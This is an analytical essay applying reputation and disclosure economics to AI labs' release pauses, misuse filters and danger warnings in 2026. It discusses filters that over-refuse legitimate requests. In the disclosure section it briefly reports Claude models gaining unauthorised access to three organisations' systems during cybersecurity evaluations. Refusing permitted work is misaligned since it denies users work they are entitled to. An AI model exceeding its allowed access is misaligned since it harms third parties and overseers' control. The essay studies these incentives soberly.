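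Gifts can also help. Ely and colleagues let the mechanic give customers money along with the repair, where later customers can see it. If the gift is large enough that motorists would come even to a mechanic who always did tune-ups, an honest mechanic can use it to prove he isn't the dishonest type. In the lab example, the gift would have to be worth at least 0.5, because users lose that much on average if the lab restricts everything. A smaller gift wouldn't change the result.

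A lab could make such a gift by refunding customers whose legitimate work it blocks. But the proof assumes that the dishonest mechanic never gives money away, and a reckless lab might offer the same refunds if they were cheap enough.

The fourth condition concerns a lab that always makes the right call, even when that hurts its reputation, perhaps because it has handed the decision to someone else. If users thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that they were dealing with such a lab, they would use it even if they expected the worst otherwise, since their expected payoff would be at least 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. A patient careful lab could then do nearly as well as if everyone trusted it.

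Below one in three, the outcome depends on how likely users think it is that the lab is reckless. Ely and colleagues show that a 2% chance that the lab always makes the right call may not outweigh a 1% chance that it is reckless. When both chances are small, the first has to be many times larger than the second, and the required ratio grows without limit as both shrink. A careful lab one release away from losing its users still needs to show that it isn't reckless, and the slight possibility that it always makes the right call doesn't help it do that.

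The fifth condition matters because the threat of something worse than losing its users can keep a lab honest. In one of the paper's examples, customers can leave in two ways, one of which hurts the long-run player more. They use the harsher one if they see a sign that the player has acted only to protect its image. A patient player then behaves well, because it would rather risk looking bad than face the harsher punishment.

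### What users learn after a release

Users learn something about a model once they have it. If it was unsafe, there may be reports of crime or accidents. Ely and colleagues show that this evidence doesn't solve the careful lab's problem as long as it is imperfect. In their version, motorists see whether earlier customers' cars worked after the repair, but the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong, so an honest repair can still fail.

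Suppose trouble follows 10% of releases of safe models and 90% of releases of unsafe ones. In any period, a careful lab has a 45% chance of making a trouble-free release and a reckless lab has a 50% chance, so a trouble-free release still multiplies the odds that a lab is reckless by 0.50/0.45, or about 1.1. The chance of a release followed by trouble is 5% for a careful lab and 50% for a reckless one, so such a release multiplies the odds by 10.

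Users who started at odds of 1:9 would leave after two releases that caused trouble, or after 28 trouble-free releases in a row. Each trouble-free release makes the lab look slightly worse, so the backward reasoning still works. A careful lab would restrict a safe model after the 27th, users would foresee that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first.

The theorem still holds, but it is much less believable as a prediction. Users would have to stay away today because of what a careful lab might do 27 releases from now. If they don't look that far ahead, the lab behaves much better. Suppose one of its releases has caused trouble and its next model is safe. At δ = 0.9, releasing the model costs the lab about 1.5 in expected future earnings, because this release or a later one might cause trouble and drive users away. Restricting it costs 3 immediately, so the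 lab releases it, which is the right decision.

Imperfect memory can also prevent the problem, but only when people remember too little to learn anything useful. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* changes the mechanic's game so that motorists see only recent repairs. The mechanic's reputation still does harm if they can see far enough back, but not if their memory is short, because then they never learn enough to change their decisions. No length of memory in between gives them useful information without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair. In the lab example, users who remember only the last four decisions never become more than 64% sure that the lab is reckless, so they keep coming even if it is.

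### Users who stay for years

Each motorist in the original model appears only once. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run aims.

In the lab example, after four releases in a row, users expect a careful lab to restrict its next model regardless of the tests, and they lose 0.5 on average if they stay. Someone who plans to use the lab only once therefore stays away. But someone who expects to need it for years would learn something valuable by staying, because a restriction would prove that the lab wasn't reckless. The lab has a 36% chance of being careful, and if it is, the user can gain 1 in every later period. For a user with δ = 0.9, that is worth 0.36 × 9 − 0.5, or about 2.7, so it makes sense to stay. The fourth release then no longer drives users away, so the backward reasoning never starts.

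A user who comes only once would produce the same information, but other people would benefit from it. The experiments in *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* suggest that people respond to this difference. Players trying to build a reputation faced significantly more challenges from opponents who stayed for the whole game than from opponents who appeared once. The paper attributes this to the value of the information, which long-run opponents can use themselves.

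A bank that builds its software around one lab's models is much more like the long-run user. It can tolerate a needless restriction for a while, and it can ask for the test results. Consumers who switch subscriptions from month to month are more like the motorists. A lab that depends mainly on large business contracts is therefore less likely to have this problem than one that depends on consumers, as long as the contracts are hard to leave.

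### How people behave in experiments

Unravelling requires a lot of foresight, so real people may not behave like this. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which one player stayed for many rounds and faced a series of short-run partners. They varied whether those partners could see the long-run player's past choices. A reputation should have helped the long-run player in some versions of the game and harmed them in others.

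Reputation seldom did harm, and it helped less than the theory predicts in cases where it should have helped. When people had to choose between protecting their reputation and improving other people's payoffs, concern for others far outweighed concern for reputation. A mechanic who behaved this way would replace a worn-out engine because the motorist needed it, even at some risk to his reputation.

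This is good evidence against expecting a complete collapse, at least when individuals make the decisions. It is weaker evidence about AI labs. Someone in an experiment may feel uncomfortable about short-changing a partner, but a company faces much higher stakes and has a communications department whose job is to consider how each release will look. Still, many people who work at labs care about the public, and the experiment suggests that such feelings can matter more than theorists assume.

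### Releasing early to look knowledgeable

A lab may want to look competent as well as careful, which can distort the timing of its decisions. Shahanaghi (2024), in *Investment Timing and Reputation*, studies a manager who must decide whether and when to make an irreversible investment. A good manager receives new information about the project in every period, while a bad one learns nothing. The manager cares about profit and about looking like a good manager.

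Investing early helps a manager's reputation most if the project succeeds and hurts it most if the project fails. Whether good managers invest too late or too early depends on how the project looked at the start. If it looked profitable, a manager with no further information would invest at once, so waiting suggests that the manager knows something, and good managers wait too long. If failure would be so costly that an uninformed manager would never invest, investing suggests that the manager knows something, and good managers invest too early.

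Suppose a lab gains 1 if it releases a safe model and loses 2 if it releases an unsafe one. Without further information, it should release the model only if the chance that it is safe is above 2/3. If the loss rises to 99, the chance has to be above 99%. When everyone initially thinks a release is too risky, a lab can show off the quality of its testing by releasing anyway. The wish to look competent would then speed up the most dangerous releases and slow down the ones that were probably safe.

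Two assumptions in Shahanaghi's model fit labs badly. First, it assumes that a bad investment does the manager serious harm. If most of the harm from an unsafe AI model fell on outsiders, a lab that didn't know whether its model was safe might release it too, and release would no longer be a sign of knowledge. Second, it assumes that everyone eventually learns whether the project was good, even if the manager never invested. If a lab never releases an AI model, outsiders may never find out whether it was safe. Shahanaghi acknowledges that this second assumption affects the results. Still, the model is a useful warning about labs that boast of their testing, because they have the most to gain from proving they were right to go ahead.

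### Misuse filters and legitimate users

Ely and colleagues' theory also covers choices that lie on a scale, such as how strictly a lab filters what users ask of a released model. Suppose later users can't see how strict the filter is, only whether serious misuse has been reported. Stricter filters make such reports rarer. The conditions for a harmful reputation then hold if users would leave both when the filter is so loose that criminals can do as they please and when it is so strict that the product is useless. If users were content with the strictest filter, a lab could choose it without driving them away.

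Customers who do security or biology research probably dislike both too little filtering and too much. They also have trouble learning from each other, because a serious crime committed with a model makes the news, while usually only the person who made a legitimate request knows that the filter blocked it. A lab that fears looking lax therefore has a reason to block too much, known as over-refusal. OpenAI's warning that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work shows that labs expect to block some of it, but not that they block too much.

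Even a good filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those and blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That could be reasonable, because helping one criminal might do more harm than frustrating 105 researchers.

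The last step the lab took is more revealing. Suppose it tightened the filter to catch 97% of malicious requests, but the filter then wrongly blocked 3% of legitimate ones. The change would stop two more malicious requests and block 19,998 more legitimate ones. This makes sense only if letting one malicious request through does about 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. If the lab's own risk estimates are far below that figure, it is probably worried about headlines.

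Anyone judging a lab's filter should ask how often it blocks legitimate requests and how often it lets harmful ones through, both at the current setting and at the next looser one. They should also ask when the lab last changed the setting, because a change that followed new evidence about what criminals can do with the model is easier to defend than one that followed bad press. If labs published how often they blocked legitimate requests, later users could see how trying to look careful affects legitimate use, and a lab would have less to gain from an overly strict filter.

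### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In late 2026 Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, a pause Amodei disclosed in an essay on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation: Anthropic had found that its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models, so it delayed some launches until it could improve them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

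The pause is separate from the delay to training that Anthropic announced in the same essay, but press reports conflated the two. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes them as a delay to training and notes that Anthropic's current models remain available. People who follow a lab closely may therefore have only a rough idea of what it has restricted, and ordinary customers probably know less.

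Under the mechanic's model, the test is whether Anthropic held back models it knew were safe to release. Its stated reason suggests that it didn't, and is specific enough for someone with access to check. According to Johnson, the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September now include METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The limits on internal use also count slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a lab that cared only about appearances would have little reason to restrict use that outsiders can't see.

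But Amodei did tell outsiders about those limits, in an essay where he asked for new laws, published 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had a lot to gain from looking careful. It also set its own standard for the filters, so a careful lab and one worried about its image could have given the same explanation.

How the pause ends should be more informative. If Anthropic resumes releases after showing that its filters catch more misuse without blocking many more legitimate requests, that would support its account. If it resumes them with much the same filters soon after a rival launches a better model, the filters probably weren't the real reason for the pause.

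Anthropic and its competitors only partly meet the conditions for a harmful reputation. Users can certainly leave, and Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers switch to a more capable product. But when one customer leaves, millions of others stay, and journalists and evaluators keep learning about the lab. A large lab is therefore very unlikely to end up like the mechanic, with no customers and no way to win them back.

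The next two conditions hold better. Outsiders can't fully check a lab's tests, so releasing a powerful model can look reckless even when it is justified. Holding back a safe model or blocking too many requests can also improve a lab's image among people who fear recklessness. The fifth condition probably fails, because angry customers can sue or join a public campaign as well as leave. These responses help only if customers can recognise a needless restriction, which is difficult without the test results.

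The remaining condition depends on whether users think a lab would make the right decision even when it would make the lab look bad. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause can't have made that easier to believe. If few users believe it, labs will probably impose too many restrictions where they fear looking reckless and make too many releases where they fear looking alarmist. That would be less severe than the complete collapse in the mechanic's story.

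## Testing whether warnings about danger are still believed

When a lab warns a government that its next model could help someone build a weapon, the government often has little to rely on except the lab's word, because the evidence is secret or depends on expert judgement. A customer, by contrast, can judge a model by trying it after its release. The government has to decide how far to believe the warning, and the lab knows that what it says now will affect how far the government believes it next time.

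### How an honest adviser ends up saying nothing useful

Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) starts with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. A policymaker with the same aims would want to know this. But racists also oppose affirmative action, so the scientist recommends it, because an honest answer would look racist and lead the policymaker to discount the scientist's other advice.

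Morris's model has two periods. In each, the world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is usually but not always right. The adviser then reports 0 or 1, with no direct penalty for either report. A decision maker hears the report and picks a number, and does best by picking the probability of state 1 given that report. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants the number to be as high as possible. Afterwards everyone sees the true state, and the decision maker reconsiders whether the adviser is good.

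In the second period the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect, so a good adviser reports honestly and a biased one always reports 1. The more the decision maker trusts the adviser, the further a report of 1 moves the decision in that period. A good reputation is therefore valuable in the first period, even to an adviser who cares only about good decisions.

If first-period reports carry any information, the biased adviser must be reporting 1 more often than the good one. Otherwise a report of 1 would raise the number without hurting the adviser's reputation, and the biased adviser would report 1 every time. So a report of 1 always damages the adviser's reputation, even when it turns out to be correct. A good adviser with evidence for state 1 therefore has to choose between improving the current decision and having more influence over later ones.

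The more the second period matters, the more often good advisers report 0 against their own evidence. A report of 1 then becomes more suspicious and less persuasive, so biased advisers gain less from making it. Morris proves that if the second period matters enough, the reports carry no information and the decision maker ignores them. The good adviser, who wanted only to help, loses as much as the decision maker.

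### A lab advising a government

In the case of a lab, state 1 means that a new model is dangerous, and the number is how strict the government's precautions are. A biased lab always warns of danger, because it is alarmist or would profit from strict rules. A careful lab wants the right precautions, and its tests are correct three-quarters of the time.

Suppose the government is 80% sure that the lab is careful, and careful labs report honestly. A warning raises the government's estimate of the danger from 50% to 67%, and a reassurance lowers it from 50% to 25%. When a model really is dangerous, a careful lab warns 75% of the time and a biased lab always does. A correct warning therefore lowers the government's trust in the lab from 80% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. A false alarm lowers it to 50%. A reassurance raises it to 100%, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, because a biased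 lab never gives one.

| Trust before the report | After a correct warning | After a false alarm | After any reassurance | How many times more the later decision must matter before honesty breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 87% | 69% | 100% | 84 |
| 80% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 34 |
| 50% | 43% | 20% | 100% | 12 |

The last column uses Morris's measure of loss, the square of the gap between the precautions taken and the right level (0 for a safe model, 1 for a dangerous one). At 80% trust, hiding a danger raises the expected loss on today's decision by 0.243 and lowers the loss on the later decision by 0.0072. The lab therefore has a reason to hide the danger only if it gives the later decision at least about 34 times as much weight as today's.

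A lab that expects far more powerful models within a few years might care that much. It may also want to avoid an alarmist reputation because of customers or investors, and Morris shows that the first-period results hold whatever the reason for caring. The required ratio falls to 12 for a lab that the government trusts only 50%, so the labs under most suspicion have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

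With the same numbers, each false alarm makes the government less likely to believe the lab's next warning. After one false alarm, the next warning raises the government's estimate to only 58%. After two, it raises the estimate to 53%, barely above the 50% the government would have assumed without advice. Yet one in four of even an honest lab's warnings will be a false alarm, because its tests are imperfect.

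The effect reverses if the government fears that the lab reassures people to keep selling. A reassurance then damages the lab even when it is true, and a lab afraid of looking reckless warns too much.

Many labs face both suspicions. Morris finds that an adviser can still report honestly when two biases are equally strong and opposite, but only if there are just two possible reports. When there are more, advisers cluster in the middle. A lab that could describe a risk as anything from negligible to extreme would tend to call it moderate. Saying that it "cannot rule out" a danger may appeal to a lab partly because the statement is hard to attack from either side, but it is often also the most accurate thing the lab can say.

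Governments may still have reason to judge labs by their warnings, because this can restrain biased labs and help to identify them. Morris finds that information disappears only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones. If that holds for AI labs, they would probably be fairly candid about a grave and immediate danger and much less candid in routine risk reports.

The result also depends on the adviser having no proof. If an adviser can show afterwards what evidence it had, concern for reputation can keep it honest. So it helps to separate the parts of a warning that others could check from the parts that rest on the lab's judgement.

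### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics accuse labs of exaggerating danger to make their products seem powerful and to encourage regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the second charge after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared AI systems to hammers that come off the production line aware that they are hammers. *Anthropic's new Mythos model* quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) makes both charges. He writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, which "is called 'existential risk,'" and that the word "frontier" in Amodei's call to slow down "sounds like statesmanship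 and functions like a moat."

Amodei answers that Anthropic has kept informing the public about risks and arguing for regulation even when this got it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. According to an analysis in Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier, and he believes the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger."

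Amodei's record gives him some support. He says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. An alarmist would have welcomed those calls, so this is evidence against alarmism. It is weaker evidence against self-interest, because a company that sells AI would have resisted a pause anyway. Exempting small companies also answers only part of the charge of regulatory capture, since strict rules could still hold back a mid-sized company that was about to catch up.

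A lab's motive can't show whether its warning is true, because a lab can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. In Morris's model, the warning's credibility depends on whether the lab would have said something different if its tests had come out differently. The best way to judge that is by how the lab's earlier warnings turned out.

### GPT-2 and the problem of scoring a warning

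In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. According to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing*, no leading lab withheld a frontier model from the public in this way again until 2026.

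When OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, it described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one. People remember the phrase "too dangerous to release" better than those doubts, and many regard GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model was weak by later standards, but the warning was early rather than baseless, because later models did make spam and propaganda much cheaper to produce.

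The GPT-2 case also shows that Morris's model is too optimistic in assuming, as Shahanaghi's does, that everyone eventually learns the truth. When a lab warns people and holds a model back, and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked. They will often count the warning as a false alarm either way, so a lab can lose credibility for a warning that helped prevent harm.

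### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from general release and let selected organisations use it to repair their own software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It also published technical details and called the model "a watershed moment for security."

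Much of this warning could be checked. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

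Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two claims Anthropic had made together. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, but its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and that much extra searching might have found many of the same flaws with older models.

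Two other results pointed the same way. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, and raised four false positives.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports on flaws in free, publicly available software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 possible flaws that the model rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

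The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found something "fishy" in the figures and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, because attackers could use a published flaw until developers fixed it. But the industry's convention is to publish flaws after about 90 days, so this reason is temporary and outsiders can eventually check the claims.

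On this evidence, the warning was right about the model's ability to build attacks, but its claim about finding flaws is unproven. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that making them widely available would force developers to fix flaws much faster. The model wasn't openly released in April, so it's unknown whether an open release then would have caused severe harm.

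In June Anthropic released a public model, Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that it is identical to the restricted Claude Mythos 5 except that it doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology and some other subjects, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic was still withholding the abilities it had warned about, though a sceptic might ask how dangerous the technology could have been if a version of it was on sale two months later. Anthropic had also predicted in May that other companies would soon have models as capable, and by September OpenAI's Astra had reached the Critical level.

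Anthropic's credibility fared better after the episode than OpenAI's did after GPT-2, mainly because people can verify a software flaw. Warnings about biological weapons or loss of control seldom come with evidence people can check.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework in 2026, argues that a lab may lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. He calls this gap a grey zone. Anthropic entered one in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

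An invented example shows how wide the zone can be in which a lab must pause but governments won't yet act. A lab thinks there is a 1% chance that its models are dangerous, and each alarming test result triples the odds. It promises to pause unless it can show that the chance is below 5%, while governments will act only once the chance is above 90%. The lab must pause after the second alarming result, which raises the chance to about 8%, but the chance doesn't pass 90% until the seventh.

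A lab that pauses whenever it sees a 1 in 12 chance that a model is dangerous will, on average, pause over a safe model eleven times out of twelve. Pausing could still be sensible, since people take precautions against much smaller chances of disaster. But anyone who judges the lab by outcomes will see mostly false alarms, and may have stopped listening by the time the evidence of danger is strong.

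Karnofsky therefore thinks that a lab pausing alone in the grey zone would mostly look like it was crying wolf, and might do more harm than good. He accepts that a lone pause could some day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he objects to promising one in advance, when nobody knows what the evidence or the politics will look like.

### A pause as an expensive warning

The best reply to Karnofsky is that a pause convinces people because it is expensive. Morris's result applies to talk that costs nothing, and he notes that costly signals can lead to very different conclusions. A lab that wanted only publicity would make a frightening announcement and carry on working, so an expensive pause is much better evidence against the marketing charge than anything a lab could say.

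When a lab pays for a pause, the expense shows that it believes its own warning. The pause is weak evidence against alarmism, because an alarmist lab would pay for one too. A government also needs to know whether the warning is correct.

Anthropic's delay to training in November 2026 did little to help governments answer either question. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", but the company's share price jumped that day, which made the delay look less like a sacrifice.

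*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. He said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." Because Anthropic didn't claim to have found a particular danger, nobody can later call the delay a false alarm, but Anthropic also gave governments no new evidence of such a danger.

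### What to publish with a pause

A lab that wants a government to act on its pause has to publish results that would have looked different if the model had been safe. It should run the same tests on older models and competitors' models, spending the same amount on each. Without that comparison, Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the rise in reported flaws was due to Mythos Preview and how much to extra searching. Outsiders should repeat the most important tests and state their limits, as AISI did.

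The lab should also explain which fixes it tried and why they failed, or people will wonder why it stopped work instead of solving the problem. It should give a probability as well as a verdict. A lab that puts the chance of danger at 1 in 12 hasn't made a mistake if the model turns out to be safe, and over many such warnings, outsiders can check whether about one in twelve was justified. If the details would help attackers, the lab can show them to a government or an outside evaluator first and publish them later.

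Advisers may withhold even solid proof if revealing it would make them look biased. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) changes Morris's model so that advisers can withhold facts but can't invent them, and the listener doesn't know whether an adviser has any. If biased advisers are more likely to have certain facts, revealing those facts makes an adviser look biased, so an adviser who cares enough about reputation withholds them. This could easily happen to AI labs, because the people most worried about a danger usually look hardest for evidence of it.

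Orzach finds that a binding promise can solve the problem if the adviser makes it before seeing the evidence. When advisers care enough about their reputations, both good and biased ones can promise to reveal everything, because listeners would take anything less as a sign of bias. A lab could make such a promise by naming its tests in advance and giving an outside body the right to publish the results, whether alarming or reassuring.

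## Testing whether the promise discourages finding or reporting danger

Outsiders can check a lab's test results and incident logs if the lab shares them, unlike most of the judgements in a warning. A promise to act on danger can give the lab a reason to hide such facts, or to avoid learning them. How strong that reason is depends partly on what people assume about a lab that stays silent.

### Why silence ought to look bad

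The economists Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) separately modeled markets in which sellers can prove how good their products are. In both models, sellers can withhold the proof but can't fake it, and nearly all of them reveal everything.

In a simple model, every lab runs the same safety test and gets a score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with each score equally likely. Customers value a silent lab at the average score of all silent labs. If no lab published its score, that average would be 5.5, so labs with a score of 6 or more would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that a silent lab had scored 5 at most, with an average of 3, so labs with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. The average for the rest is 2, so labs with a 3 publish, followed by those with a 2. In the end, only labs with a score of 1 stay silent, and customers value them at 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

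Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. After two labs had disclosed incidents, people had more reason to wonder about the others.

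### When outsiders can't tell what a lab knows

Unravelling stops early if a silent lab might have nothing to report. Dye (1985) showed that when investors can't tell whether a firm has a piece of information, firms with bad news can pass for firms with no news.

Suppose half the labs in the example have no score, perhaps because the test was inconclusive, and can't prove that they have none. Most silent labs are now ordinary labs without a score, so customers value a silent lab at about 4.6. Labs that scored 5 or more still publish, but those that scored 4 or less do better by saying nothing.

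| Labs with no score | Scores that labs hide | Customers' valuation of a silent lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | At most the lowest | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1 to 4 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1 to 5 | 5.4 |

Even when only one lab in ten has no score, the worst results, which the public most needs to see, are missing.

AI labs often don't know what their models have done. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of a model's actions during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, and which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. If asked in July about a fourth incident, the company could honestly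 have said it knew of none, but a lab that had found one and kept quiet could have said the same.

### Rules that reward not looking

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let the firm choose whether to run a test. They found that forcing firms to disclose their test results can stop them from testing.

To see why, suppose three models in four are safe and a test costs 5. Customers pay 80 for a model shown to be safe, nothing for one shown to be dangerous, and 60 for one they know to be untested. If labs can choose whether to publish their results, customers assume that a silent lab got a bad result, because they know testing is cheap. A lab that stays silent therefore earns nothing, while a lab that tests earns an average of 0.75 × 80 − 5 = 55, so the lab tests.

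Now suppose a new law requires labs to publish every test result. If labs obey it, customers can infer that a lab that publishes nothing hasn't tested. They will still pay 60 for its model, which is more than the 55 the lab would earn by testing, so it doesn't test. If the lab has also promised to pause whenever it finds danger, and each pause costs 40, it would earn only 45 by testing and has even more reason not to.

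The obvious remedy is to require labs to look for danger as well as report it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. It wanted California's law to require monitoring of new models during development, in addition to incident reports. But a lab could still test half-heartedly, giving a model too little time or too few tools to show what it can do, and then truthfully report the low score.

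### Whether to declare that a model has met the trigger

Suppose a lab has run the test and knows that its model meets the trigger for a pause. Declaring this costs K, which includes the pause itself and any business lost as a result. If the lab hides the result, outsiders find out with probability q, and the lab then loses L. A lab that cares only about money is under pressure to hide the result whenever

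K > q·L.

If K = 100, q = 0.2 and L = 300, the lab loses 60 on average by hiding the danger and 100 by declaring it, so it does better to hide it. If K = 50, it does better to declare it. At K = 100, the lab would declare the danger if q rose above one in three or L rose above 500.

Labs probably conceal results outright less often than they interpret unclear evidence in their own favor. Let x be the lab's estimate of the probability that the model meets the trigger, and suppose the lab gets into trouble later only if the model really did meet it. The lab then declares the trigger met only if the cost of declaring, K, is less than x·q·L. With q = 0.2 and L = 300, the lab must be more than 83% sure before it will declare if K is 50, but only more than 17% sure if K is 10.

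A lab may have promised to act as soon as it can't rule a danger out. If acting would be expensive, the standard of proof the lab applies can drift far from the written one. This can happen without anyone lying, if people ask for one more test whenever the results would require the lab to act.

The chance of detection also varies with the kind of fact. The victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did. But when a lab judges that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability, there is no victim, and often only the lab's own staff know enough to dispute the judgement. The temptation is therefore greatest for judgements about capability, on which many triggers depend.

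### The pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky has described this pressure first-hand. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next capability levels concerned automating AI research and helping with weapons of mass destruction. If the company declared that a model had reached one of them, it would need far stronger safeguards, including security against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be much the same.

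K was enormous in the formula. Karnofsky also thought the public would gain little if one company paused alone. He says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His account of the pressure is believable, partly because it is awkward for his employer, though it also supported the policy change he had spent about a year pushing for. His view that the judgment calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people tend to find a conclusion reasonable when they badly need it, and outsiders can't easily review the borderline cases.

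Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025, when it entered the grey zone over chemical and biological misuse, also fits the formula. Karnofsky describes the goal of making its stronger protections hard to get around as ambitious but achievable. So the company felt pressure to find its models safe when it could not manage the consequences of finding otherwise, but in this case it could manage them, and it acted on weak evidence.

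The rewritten policy removes most of that pressure. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on how risky its models are, and a bad finding no longer commits it to a pause. Karnofsky expects these reports to be easier to write honestly.

Critics reply that removing the consequence also removes the protection, because a report that a model is dangerous protects nobody if the lab carries on anyway. Some say people chose their careers partly because they believed Anthropic would pause. The pressure Karnofsky felt might have been a sign that the old promise was working, since a promise that puts nobody under pressure is unlikely to change what a company does.

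Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier lab would have slowed down much on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic gave up very little protection and got rid of a bad incentive; otherwise, it gave up something valuable. It's hard to know now whether he is right, because the company dropped the promise before declaring that any model had reached those levels.

The formula suggests a partial way out of this disagreement. With q = 0.2 and L = 300, the lab hides a dangerous result if the consequence of declaring it costs 100, so the policy produces neither honesty nor protection. A consequence that costs nothing produces only honesty, while one that costs 50 can produce both. If better monitoring raised q to 0.5, the lab would do better to declare the result even if the consequence cost 140. People who want to restore a costly pause to the policy therefore need to make dangerous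 results much harder to hide.

### When the threat of exposure makes labs say less

A firm greenwashes when it advertises its environmental successes and leaves out its failures. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a firm that might greenwash when campaigners can audit it and punish it for omissions. Under some conditions, the threat of punishment makes firms less open, because a firm that publishes nothing can't easily be accused of reporting only its successes.

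An invented example shows how this could happen to a lab with one good test result and one bad one. The table gives the value of each choice to two labs. People tend to assume the best when the first lab says nothing and the worst when the second says nothing.

| What the lab publishes | Lab with a good name | Lab with a poor name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both results | 0 | 0 |
| Only the good result, with no audits | 8 | 8 |
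| Only the good result, with a 50% chance of a penalty of 20 | −2 | −2 |
| Nothing | 4 | −6 |

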